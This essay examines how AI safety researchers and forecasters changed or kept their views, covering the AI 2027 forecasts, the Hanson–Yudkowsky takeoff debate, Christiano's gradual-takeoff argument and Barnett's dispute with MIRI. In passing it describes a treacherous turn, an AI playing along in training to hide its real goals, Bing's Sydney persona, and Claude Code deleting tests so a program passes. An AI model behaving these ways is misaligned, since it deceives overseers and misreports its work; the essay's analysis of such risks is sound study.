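The team may still have changed its forecasts because of the report rather than the acceleration it described. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, and asked why they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. In April the team had given such claims little weight. Company staff have an incentive to exaggerate, so waiting for outsiders with access to the company made sense, but the team might have changed its forecasts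 sooner if it had trusted the companies more.

Others thought the forecasters had updated too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the report was evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates doubt that such automation would quickly produce AI that can do everything else, because collecting data in other fields takes time, and METR had not studied that question. Tadepalli published this criticism less than two weeks after the update, and it challenges an assumption that the report could not have tested.

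### One assumption, several causes

Estimates of early speedups to AI research have now moved the forecasts in both directions. titotal criticised how the old model treated these speedups in June 2025, METR's trial suggested in July that they were small or even negative, and the December model lowered its estimates of them. The November 2026 report then suggested that AI was speeding up research by more than *AI 2027* had predicted for that date. The December change may have been a reasonable response to good criticism or evidence, but whatever caused it, it took the team further from what METR later found at Anthropic.

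Between April 2025 and November 2026, the forecasters admitted mistakes, withdrew an argument, added a disclaimer and replaced a method. The forecast also moved later for a time, which Lifland attributed partly to corrections. An observer who compared only the start and end of that period would see slightly earlier forecasts and might conclude that the critics had achieved nothing.

The code for the original model is public, so anyone could measure how much the criticism affected the model by correcting only the mistakes titotal found in the April 2025 version and seeing how far its forecast date moves. Measuring the effect on Lifland's own forecast would also require knowing how much he trusted the model that July and how much METR's trial had already changed his mind, but he recorded only the total change in his forecast.

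## Did critics or events turn AI safety researchers towards gradual takeoff?

The shift towards gradual takeoff is older and larger than the change in the *AI 2027* forecasts, and it is harder to trace because it happened across a whole field. In the 2000s, the best-known thinkers in AI safety expected a sudden takeoff, in which one AI system would far surpass humanity within weeks or even hours. By 2019, more and more researchers expected takeoff to last years and to involve many systems. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued in 2008 against a sudden takeoff. AI has in some ways developed as he expected, but that alone doesn't show that he changed researchers' minds.

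### Three kinds of credit

Hanson could deserve credit for being right, for being heard or for causing the change. He was right if takeoff turns out to be gradual. He was heard if people in the field knew his arguments and took them into account. He caused the change if some of those people would otherwise have expected a sudden takeoff for longer.

Later events can show at most that Hanson was right. OpenAI would have built GPT-3 even if nobody in AI safety had read him, so GPT-3 can't show who had. To find that out, an observer needs records of what people read, cited and said at the time.

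Events can also make someone look more right than they were. They may confirm a side claim without testing the main one, or move opinion towards someone whose original estimate was unreasonable. One sceptic of Yudkowsky's forecasting record gives the example of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though these stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster may have noticed something others missed and still have been badly overconfident.

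### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began their debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, continued it in person in 2011, and were still writing about it in 2013. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and that the economy would then grow extremely fast. They disagreed about whether one AI could leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky thought it could, by repeatedly redesigning itself, a process he called "FOOM". He thought that perhaps ten important insights separated existing programs from such a system, and that a small team might find them. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, so the team would not need much computing power.

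Hanson expected AI to improve as most technologies do, through thousands of small advances by many people. Competing designs would converge on whatever worked, as they had with earlier inventions, and companies would then copy and trade improvements. The whole economy would speed up, without any single system pulling far ahead. He also objected to the method of Yudkowsky, who drew many of his conclusions from the evolution of the human brain. Hanson argued that people can always find a theory that fits the past, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions, such as those of economics.

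### Risk without a sudden jump

Hanson's argument threatened the case for worrying about AI because much of that case depended on a sudden jump in capability. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces this dependence in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others, it can overpower them, and developers get no chance to learn from smaller failures. The system can also behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. If progress is gradual, people should see weaker systems try to turn on them and fail.

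In February 2018, two publications argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on the 23rd. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published his essay *Takeoff Speeds* the next day.

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect on the world. He called takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or 4%. Even his slow takeoff would therefore be the most dramatic economic change in history, and several readers thought the name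 was misleading.

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to be the best argument against him. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, but they have no science and almost no technology, so a modest improvement in a brain seems able to produce an enormous jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so nothing had made them as good at it as their brains allowed. He argued that AI developers will try to make every version useful, and so should get much more out of an AI system equivalent to a chimpanzee.

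AI Impacts looked at how often other technologies had jumped, measuring each jump by how many years of normal progress arrived at once. In 2007, for example, the best chess programs gained a bit more than five years' progress in one step. The group had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology, one of them in nuclear weapons. It then considered reasons why AI might be an exception and found none of them convincing. One was that a company could copy a finished AI onto millions of computers overnight. The group answered that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread just as fast, but it causes no jump because everyone already has one that is slightly worse.

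Christiano and Grace both still saw a risk from AI. They argued that people might deploy AI systems throughout the economy before learning how to give them the right goals, and that human values would then gradually lose their influence over the future. One researcher argued that even if people noticed the problem early, they might not fix it, because a badly aligned system could be hard to fix and still useful enough for companies to keep using.

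### What prompted each of them

By the following year, others were documenting the change. Tom Adamczewski wrote his essay in February 2019, at the Governance of AI Programme in Oxford, and published it in May. His colleague Ben Garfinkel had questioned the older arguments in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Garfinkel explained his doubts at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

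| | Whose work they mention | Why they took up the question |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Hanson, AI Impacts | He did not understand the case for fast takeoff and wanted somebody to state it; the answer affects strategy |
| Grace's group | No individual thinkers | Some plans for AI make sense only if there is a jump |
| Adamczewski | Bostrom, Christiano, Grace, Garfinkel | It was unclear which arguments actually motivated people in the field |
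| Garfinkel | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano, Grace, Ngo and others | Large donations and many careers rested on arguments that few people had examined |

None of them said that a development in AI led them to take up the question. Garfinkel comes closest to describing a change of mind. He found the classic arguments quite convincing at first, but later thought that several did not work as written. He was also uneasy about the arguments that replaced them, some of which consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have wanted people to commit millions of dollars based on those posts alone.

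These accounts are not independent. Adamczewski wrote that many of the ideas in his essay were originally Garfinkel's, which is much stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary acknowledgement would be. He also thanked Richard Ngo, who had made his own list of shifts in the field that year, for help with earlier versions. Counting the three as independent sources would overstate the evidence that the field as a whole had changed.

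Part of what they saw may come from a change in who counted as working on AI safety, as a reader of Adamczewski's essay suggested. Some people had surely worried in 2010 that criminals or governments would misuse AI, but nobody then considered them part of the AI safety community.

### What the dates rule out

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, four months after the essays by Christiano and AI Impacts. GPT-3 followed in the early summer of 2020. By then Adamczewski had described the shift in print, and *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, written fourteen months after the essays, had called them forceful and well received. Language models therefore can't have started the move towards gradual takeoff. Garfinkel's interview appeared a few weeks after GPT-3, so judging by the date alone, the model could have influenced it, but he gave his talk two years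 earlier.

The dates allow for earlier deep learning results to have changed researchers' minds, but the most famous of these made a jump seem more likely. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and outperformed it after three days of practice. He counted this as evidence against Hanson, who had stressed the value of accumulated knowledge. AI Impacts also listed AlphaZero, a successor that mastered chess as well, among the arguments for a jump. It replied that a single jump, in a field advancing on many fronts, would be little guide to where to expect the next one. If researchers had simply been reacting to famous results, they should have moved towards sudden takeoff in 2016 and 2017.

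Less dramatic results could have had the opposite effect. From 2012, researchers improved their systems largely by training bigger networks on more computing power, and progress of this kind looks steady. In his interview, Garfinkel described AI progress as steady too, with systems learning to do a few more human tasks each year. He also used deep learning to argue against a different part of the classic case, the claim that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. He noted that programs had already learned to recognise faces, although nobody can write down exactly how to do it. Deep learning may therefore have made people more receptive to the argument for gradual takeoff before anyone put it to them clearly.

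### Readers who changed their minds

The best evidence that criticism caused some of the change comes from people who read Christiano and described how it affected their views. One reader moved towards gradual takeoff mainly because of the section on chimpanzees, having never noticed that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence. Another had no firm view beforehand and moved strongly in the same direction. A third wrote that the arguments had significantly changed many people's opinions. The first reader's account is the most informative because it identifies which step in the argument changed their view, and that step does not depend on any AI development.

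At least one reader became less confident in gradual takeoff after reading Christiano's defence of it. The reader already knew his opinion and had expected a careful defence to be more convincing. This was a reasonable response, and it is evidence that people were weighing the argument and not simply deferring to its author. But people who comment are not a representative sample of the field, and readers whose views an essay doesn't change often write nothing.

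The change soon affected what people worked on. In the discussion of *Any rebuttals*, one researcher said that gradual takeoff was now a premise of most of his research. He basically accepted the arguments for it but had held back from fully agreeing because many people he knew still expected a fast takeoff.

*Any rebuttals* relied on the lack of a reply as well as the arguments. The longer nobody answered Christiano and AI Impacts, the less weight it gave to the possibility that believers in fast takeoff were right. Holden Karnofsky had reasoned similarly when experts failed to produce objections to *Superintelligence*. In the takeoff case, the inference was weaker than it looked. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that his colleagues still disagreed and had not had time to write a response. Yudkowsky replied in 2021, more than three years after the essays.

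### Was Hanson heard?

Christiano had considered Hanson's arguments. In the discussion of his own post, he called Hanson a central example of someone who expects slow takeoff. He added that he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI would be messy and have lots of parts, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case. Garfinkel knew the arguments too, since the works discussed in his interview include the 2008 debate and two later pieces by Hanson.

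Whether Hanson changed anyone's mind is less clear. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having taken over Hanson's role, reviving some of his old arguments and adding new ones. Yudkowsky also saw a strong resemblance, complaining in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that Christiano's essay could have come from Hanson's side of the debate. He meant this as an insult, but the comparison is credible because he knew Hanson's arguments better than almost anyone.

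The content of the later work is mixed evidence of the critics' influence. Christiano measured takeoff by the growth of the economy, as an economist would, and Yudkowsky found this way of thinking alien. AI Impacts began with the record of past technologies, much as Hanson had recommended. But both approaches are common outside AI safety, so Christiano and Grace could have learned them elsewhere. Christiano's central point, that a slightly worse system would come first, is also simple enough to think of without help.

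Ten years passed between the debate and the essays, and in that time *Superintelligence* brought the older argument to a much larger audience. So if Hanson's criticism had an effect, it was slow and probably needed Christiano or somebody like him to repeat it. Hanson's version may have been harder to accept because it came with predictions about computer copies of human brains and seemed to make the danger much smaller. Christiano asked readers to give up the idea of a sudden jump but let them keep their concern about alignment. This fits the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that people in political disputes give up secondary beliefs more easily than central ones.

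The change is a good example of uptake, since people in the field dropped an assumption after a critic attacked it. But the example is slightly uncomfortable because they then found new arguments for the same conclusion. The new arguments may well be better, though Adamczewski observed that their supporters had generally set them out in less detail than the old ones, and Garfinkel agreed.

### Scoring the debate

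In 2023, a blogger searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later progress had tested. The blogger scored them by judging which man's view would have left a believer less surprised.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer to the truth by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
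| Would emulations of human brains arrive before AI software? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, once designs became standard | No | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Did progress require much more computing power? | Yes, to a large extent | No, better algorithms mattered far more | Hanson |
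| Would AI need the knowledge that people had accumulated? | Yes | Much less than Hanson thought | Unclear |
| Would a few deep insights be enough? | No | Yes | Unclear |

The blogger judged that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky overall, or about as well if one gives Cyc a lot of weight. Several readers raised serious objections.

Some of them challenged the conclusion about sharing. Developers usually train each new language model from scratch. They can merge two networks by averaging the numbers inside them, but this generally works only if the two began from the same starting point and shared their early training. Developers therefore can't simply combine the knowledge of two models that different companies built separately. However, hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text GPT-4 had written, which is a kind of sharing.

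Others defended Yudkowsky on computing power. One reader thought that sending modern AI research papers back to 2008 would help more than sending modern AI chips, because researchers could have got a long way with the computers they had, and nobody would have known what to do with the chips. Another noted that training a language model takes enormous computing power, but a laptop can run a trained one. The blogger replied that models small enough for a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and could not keep learning.

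The strongest objection is that one fairly simple design, the transformer, turned out to be able to translate, write programs and answer questions about almost anything. Hanson had admired Cyc because he thought AI would need a great mass of separately assembled knowledge and skills, so on one reading of his view, deep learning should hardly have worked at all. Yudkowsky has said that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist, and has claimed that he himself argued at the time that simple designs would generalise. The blogger searched the debate and found no clear statement of that prediction. Yudkowsky did predict that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that could be true whether or not its design was simple.

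The same models also support Hanson's view, because developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, but it only had to learn a board game with fixed rules. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a messier video game, started by learning from records of human play.

All seven questions concern progress towards human-level AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving itself, and nothing had tested that directly by 2023. A score in Hanson's favour is therefore weak evidence that he was right about takeoff, and no evidence that he influenced anyone in 2018.

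### Did language models entrench the change?

Language models could still have made belief in a gradual takeoff more common, even though the belief did not begin with them. Companies released them one after another, each somewhat better than the last, which makes a gradual takeoff easy to imagine. But people who already had firm opinions mostly took the models as confirmation. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that many abilities had seemed to click into place at once in GPT-3, and that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone against Hanson even more than Yudkowsky himself had expected. Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, was still barely useful and would improve smoothly.

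Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's habit of saying that such developments had caught his opponents "flat-footed". He argued that if two views predict the same things until just before the end of the world, neither should get credit for what happens in the meantime. People who claim that events have proved them right need to have said beforehand what they expected.

Christiano then made a rough forecast that Codex might quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year and double annually after that. Starting from $10 million in 2022, this gives $160 million in 2026. By February of that year, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at about sixteen times that rate. Christiano had underestimated how steep the rise would be, though a steep rise can still be smooth. His error doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky had said that he wouldn't be entitled to feel very surprised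 by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument, which its authors connect with OpenAI, that it may be safest for powerful AI to arrive soon and improve slowly. They found this argument stronger than they had expected, and stronger than many people in AI safety seemed to assume. Gradual takeoff, which in 2018 had been a correction to an argument for caution, could now support building AI sooner, a conclusion that an AI company has commercial reasons to like. Some of the idea's later popularity may therefore come from people finding it convenient. To separate this from the effect of the models themselves, an observer would need to know what the same researchers thought about takeoff in 2019 and again a few years later.

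### AI that speeds up AI research

Since 2025, the argument for a fast takeoff has returned in a new form, because AI has begun to do a significant share of AI research. The new argument depends only on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, not on a sudden discovery by a small project.

Christiano had described this loop in 2021. At some point, he said, AI would make the whole field's research twice as fast. It might take another six months for AI to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

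6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In practice, shortages of chips or the time needed for experiments would stop the process before it reached infinite speed. The process is continuous, but it could still take the world from a modest acceleration to something unrecognisable within a year. The result depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each takes 80% as long as the last, all the doublings together take 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If they don't shorten, research speeds up exponentially but never reaches infinite speed.

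AI Impacts had dismissed this kind of argument in 2018 on the grounds that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. It said it would reconsider if somebody found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. The best candidate so far is METR's report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by November 2026, mostly because of AI. This is close to the milestone Christiano described, though at one company rather than across the field. It is evidence that the loop has started, but one measurement can't show whether the next doubling will be quicker.

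The report supports part of what Christiano said in 2021. He expected AI to automate AI research gradually, well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure the speed of AI progress, and said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world.

Another part of Christiano's forecast looks less secure. He expected less powerful AI to transform the world, and to raise economic growth far above normal for years, before extremely powerful AI appeared. AI has so far had little visible effect on world growth. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI could replace a company's human researchers during 2027. If that is right, and if far more capable systems follow within a year or so, there will be no time for four years of 19% growth before they arrive. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI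 had improved in small steps throughout.

Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this combination. He argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of most of the economy, so growth would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. But Christiano's view also implies normal growth today if takeoff has not yet begun. The evidence is about equally likely on either view, so it should hardly change how likely anyone thinks each one is.

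Observers now disagree about whether takeoff has begun. People in the older debate treated AI as having a single level of ability that would at some point pass the human level. Current systems are better than most people at programming and mathematics but worse at many other things, so some think takeoff is under way in a form nobody modelled. Others answer that the world has clearly not been transformed, and that a takeoff starting now would be what Christiano called fast.

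### If takeoff turns out to be fast

If takeoff turns out to be fast, Hanson will have been wrong about the main question, though still right that AI needed vast computing power. The record would still show that Christiano and Garfinkel knew his arguments. A fast takeoff also wouldn't weaken the evidence that Christiano's essay changed readers' minds before GPT-3 existed, because people can be persuaded of something false.

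A fast takeoff would count against Christiano less than his reputation as a gradualist suggests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, he still gave it a probability of about one in three. An imaginary rival who gave it 95% would have assigned fast takeoff about 2.9 times the probability Christiano did (0.95 / 0.33), but Christiano would have assigned gradual takeoff about 13 times the probability the rival did (0.67 / 0.05). A fast takeoff would count much more against someone who took his essay as grounds for confidence in gradual takeoff.

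A reversal would also change what outsiders should conclude from the episode. If takeoff is gradual, an argument led researchers to correct a mistake years before events could have forced them to, which is a reason to trust them on untested questions. If takeoff is fast, the same openness to argument led them away from the truth, and some of them will have spent years on safety research that assumed more warning than they were going to get.

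## How should an observer read a position that did not change?

In September 2025, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion by 2008. In the years between, critics repeatedly attacked his arguments, and companies built language models that he had not foreseen.

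Yudkowsky and Soares may be ignoring their critics or ignoring events. Or perhaps no criticism or event so far contradicts their view, in which case they are right to keep it. The unchanged conclusion fits all three explanations, so an observer has to examine the reasoning behind it.

An observer can most easily check whether a person ignored critics, because a reasoned reply shows that the person considered the criticism, even if their position stayed the same. Checking whether the person ignored an event is harder, because the observer has to know what the person expected beforehand.

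### When an event should change nothing

An event gives little reason to change a belief if the event was about equally likely to happen whether the belief was true or false. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so multiplying the odds by it barely changes them.

Suppose three forecasters each think it 90% likely that alignment is too hard to solve in time, which means odds of 9 to 1. A company then releases a language model that answers ethical questions sensibly. The forecasters differ only in how likely they had thought this was:

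| What the forecaster had expected | Chance of such a model if alignment is too hard | Chance if it is not | Belief after the model succeeds | Belief if it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success either way | 95% | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Success mainly if alignment is manageable | 30% | 90% | 75% | 98% |
| Failure either way | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The forecaster in the bottom row is astonished by the model and is still right not to change position. Surprise alone doesn't show that a belief was wrong, but it does show that the forecaster misjudged how AI would develop, so an outsider should trust that person's other forecasts about AI progress less.

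An observer can use the last column to check a claim of no change. The forecaster in the top row would have become more confident if the model had failed, so its success must lower their confidence slightly, from 90% to 89.7%. It is inconsistent to treat failure as support for a belief and success as irrelevant to it. But a result that someone fully expected should move them much less than the opposite result would have.

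Small changes can also add up. An event with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers a 90% belief to 88%, which most people would round to no change. Ten independent events of that kind would lower it to 49%. A person who starts at 99% and sees fairly strong contrary evidence, with a ratio of one third, would still be at 97%, and would probably describe themselves as almost certain both times.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

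GPT-4 usually does what its users mean, and it gives reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people thought that this refuted MIRI, because they remembered Yudkowsky saying that AI would fail to understand human values. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, called that a misreading and made a narrower argument. It depends on keeping three problems apart:

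- Understanding: the AI has an accurate idea of what people value. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought this was the problem.
- Specification: people have an explicit function that they can use to rate any outcome as good or bad. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, since it might lie or stay silent.
- Caring: the AI actually pursues what people value. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always thought this would be hard, and he did not claim that GPT-4 had solved it.

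His claim is about specification. He argued that people at MIRI used to describe specification as hard too, mainly because human values are complex. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. A safe wish would have to include that she be alive and unhurt, along with countless other things the wisher wants.

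Barnett thought GPT-4 made this look easier, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a plain-language answer about as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models to supply an adequate "human value function", which developers could then try to make an AI care about. He concluded that people at MIRI should probably consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

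A commenter called Linch restated the argument in the discussion below the post. If someone had told you in 2000 that a 100-line computer program could specify human values perfectly, you would have concluded that human values were not very complicated, although you would still have had to get an AI to follow the program. By 2023 something like that program existed, though it was part of GPT-4 rather than 100 lines long, and it specified human values about as well as a thoughtful person could, not perfectly. It had also arrived before superintelligence. If AI had understood human values only on becoming superintelligent, nobody could have used that understanding to build the superintelligence safely.

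Barnett accepted this summary, but added that he was making no claim about how badly things would go if developers got the values slightly wrong.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said MIRI's argument had always been about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions, and that better predictions would not help with that. He admitted that he hadn't expected GPT-4, and said this was why his older explanations did not guard against the misunderstanding that the argument was about prediction.

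Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. He had said more than once that MIRI did not expect AI to misunderstand people. He guessed that Yudkowsky had heard the cruder argument so often that he was now answering it by habit.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why an AI might understand people without caring about them. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry too, so training that improves its general ability will tend to correct both, but not caring about people doesn't make it worse at chemistry.

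A reader objected that developers can make training penalise bad behaviour, just as reality penalises false beliefs. If half of the training examples reward good behaviour, training pushes the system to learn good behaviour as strongly as it pushes the system to learn facts. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that is supposed to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe but wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds for now will get it what it wants, it behaves exactly as the intended AI would and receives the same rewards in training.

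This is the Bayesian condition in another form. If an AI that cares about people and an AI that is only playing along would both answer moral questions well, then good answers are no evidence about which one developers have built. But someone who dismisses good behaviour for this reason cannot also claim to know that GPT-4 does not care. One commenter asked what anyone could have observed inside a language model that would justify that claim.

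Bensinger also asked what an AI adds, since developers could always have consulted a person about whether an outcome was good. Others pointed out that a person would be too slow to consult on every decision and would lack most of the context, while a language model could be part of the system making the decisions. That seems like a real advantage, though it doesn't make the model's judgement any better than a person's.

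Soares saw the quality of that judgement as the main difficulty within specification. He thought answering everyday moral questions was very different from identifying something that would still be good after a powerful AI had pursued it as hard as possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took a similar view, wrote that GPT-4's common sense had to be some evidence that alignment was easier, because people would have been alarmed if it had none. But the model had learned to give answers that people approve of on brief reflection, and he expected such approval to be a poor guide for a much more capable system.

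Soares also guessed that being able to aim an AI at any chosen goal was at least 80% of the problem, which leaves at most 20% for choosing the goal. Some invented figures show how he and Barnett could both be right. Suppose success requires solving both parts, and that the chances of solving them are independent, at 10% for aiming and 50% for choosing the goal. The chance of success is then 5%. If GPT-4 raises the 50% to 90%, the chance of success rises to 9%. Barnett might emphasise that this is nearly double, but the chance of disaster has fallen only from 95% to 91%, so someone at MIRI could fairly say that the outlook was much the same.

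### What MIRI had said before

Whether MIRI should have moved depends on its baseline, meaning what its members believed before language models. Barnett supported his account with quotations, and Bensinger went through many of them one by one. These are the most important:

| Text | In favour of Barnett's reading | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | A safe wish has to contain all the judgements that the wisher would make | Yudkowsky used the same example in a 2011 paper and placed the problem in the AI's goals |
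| A talk by Yudkowsky (2016) | To explain why alignment is hard, he tells a story about programmers who give an AI the wrong goal, making people smile | The AI in the story talks with its programmers in good English, so its problem is not a lack of understanding |
| MIRI's technical research agenda | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | The same passage warns that an AI clever enough to work out those intentions may still not follow them |
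| Soares's paper on value learning (2016) | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | Bensinger took "extracting" to include connecting those preferences to the AI's goals |
| A page on the site Arbital, probably by Yudkowsky (2017) | A function that turns a physical description of the universe into our true values "probably solves the whole problem" | The function has to capture those values completely, not as well as an average person would |

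Barnett seems right that MIRI presented specification as a hard problem in its own right. Bensinger said MIRI had never considered an explicit value function an important part of alignment, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the Arbital page. He conceded that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing", and that its staff had used it for a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem.

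Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that they had separated knowing from caring long before GPT-4. MIRI drew the distinction explicitly in both its research agenda and its value-learning paper, which it published before any language model could have cast doubt on its position. An observer can therefore rule out that they invented the distinction afterwards to save their position.

The old texts don't settle the main point Barnett and MIRI were arguing about. None of the quoted passages gives a probability that a rough but usable guide to human values would exist years before superintelligence, or explains how much such a guide would help. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Without knowing what they would have predicted about alignment in that situation, nobody can work out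 how much they should have changed their position.

As evidence of what he had expected, Soares recalled a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 with people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He recalled predicting that these questions would be no harder for the models than any others. If he remembered correctly, GPT-4's performance in 2023 did not surprise him and gave him little reason to change his position.

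Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that GPT-3 had come out in 2020. GPT-3 could have changed Soares's expectations, leaving him unsurprised by GPT-4. Soares's recollection is good evidence about his view just before GPT-4, but Barnett was comparing 2023 with MIRI's writings from 2007 to 2017. Only a prediction from before GPT-3 could show that Soares had expected this all along.

### Reading an old position fairly

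An observer should therefore check dates first, and use what someone wrote before the earliest event that could have changed their mind, not just before the most famous one.

The context of a quotation can also change how well it supports a claim about an earlier position. Barnett suggested that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only just before it matched people at everything, too late for its understanding to help with alignment. He cited a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English. A reader then supplied the rest of the remark, which compared the gap to the one between a computer that plays legal chess and one that beats grandmasters, which took a few decades to close. The full remark is about how soon one ability follows another, and "a few decades" leaves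 plenty of time to use language models for alignment, so it gives Barnett some support, but less than the excerpt does.

Another common mistake is to test a strong claim with a weak result, or the reverse. GPT-4 is strong evidence against MIRI's claim if MIRI said that even average human judgement would be hard to put into a machine, but it can't refute the claim if MIRI said only that a perfect specification would be hard. Barnett saw this problem and argued for the lower standard because the essay about wishes describes judgements an ordinary person would make. He was probably right about the essay, but the Arbital page sets a much higher standard.

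Authors know things about their own beliefs that readers don't, so their testimony deserves some weight. But hindsight can distort their memories, and they have no special authority over what their words conveyed. One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 would know better what they said than someone who had read them in 2008, and that this applied to Yudkowsky too. Another said they found it hard, in middle age, to recall their own major changes of mind. If many careful readers took an essay to mean something its author never believed, GPT-4 may be evidence against their reading of the essay but not against the author's beliefs.

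A summary that the other side accepts is more useful than a clever quotation. Barnett accepted Linch's summary, but none of the replies summarized MIRI's old view in a way that both Barnett and MIRI endorsed. A year later, Barnett still stood by the content of his post but regretted its careless wording. He restated his main point as being about a belief common on the forum LessWrong around 2015, that an AI would follow its instructions so literally that the result would be disastrous. He wrote that language models usually follow the intention behind an instruction.

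This version is clearer, but its claim is about a community instead of three people and about behaviour instead of specification. Different evidence also applies to it. For example, in 2025 a user of Claude Code complained that it would try to make a program pass its tests by deleting the tests, which is close to the literalness that the old stories described.

### Collier's review

The best-known recent charge that MIRI ignores evidence comes from Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk* of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier, who takes the risk from superintelligent AI seriously, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of being "selectively permeable to evidence", using facts about current AI when these help their case and falling back on pure reasoning when they don't.

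In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because companies grow AI systems through training instead of crafting them by hand, the systems will have strange goals that nobody chose. But according to Collier, Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand and expected its values to change suddenly as it improved itself. If both methods lead to the same result, it is hard to see why the method should count as evidence.

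Learning which method companies will use to build AI can still count as evidence if one method is more dangerous than the other. Suppose someone in 2006 thought disaster 90% likely with crafted AI and 97% likely with grown AI. Learning that companies would grow AI should make them more worried, even though "almost certain" describes both figures fairly well. Yudkowsky seems to have reasoned this way. In the discussion of Barnett's post, he wrote that the success of deep learning was a huge update against solving alignment, because such systems are so opaque, and that the central role of language models might be a small update in favour. So events did change his view of the problem, mostly by making him more pessimistic, although his conclusion stayed the same.

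Collier's other main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney to show how strangely AI can turn out. Collier objects that they never mention how well companies have since dealt with the problem. She writes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare.

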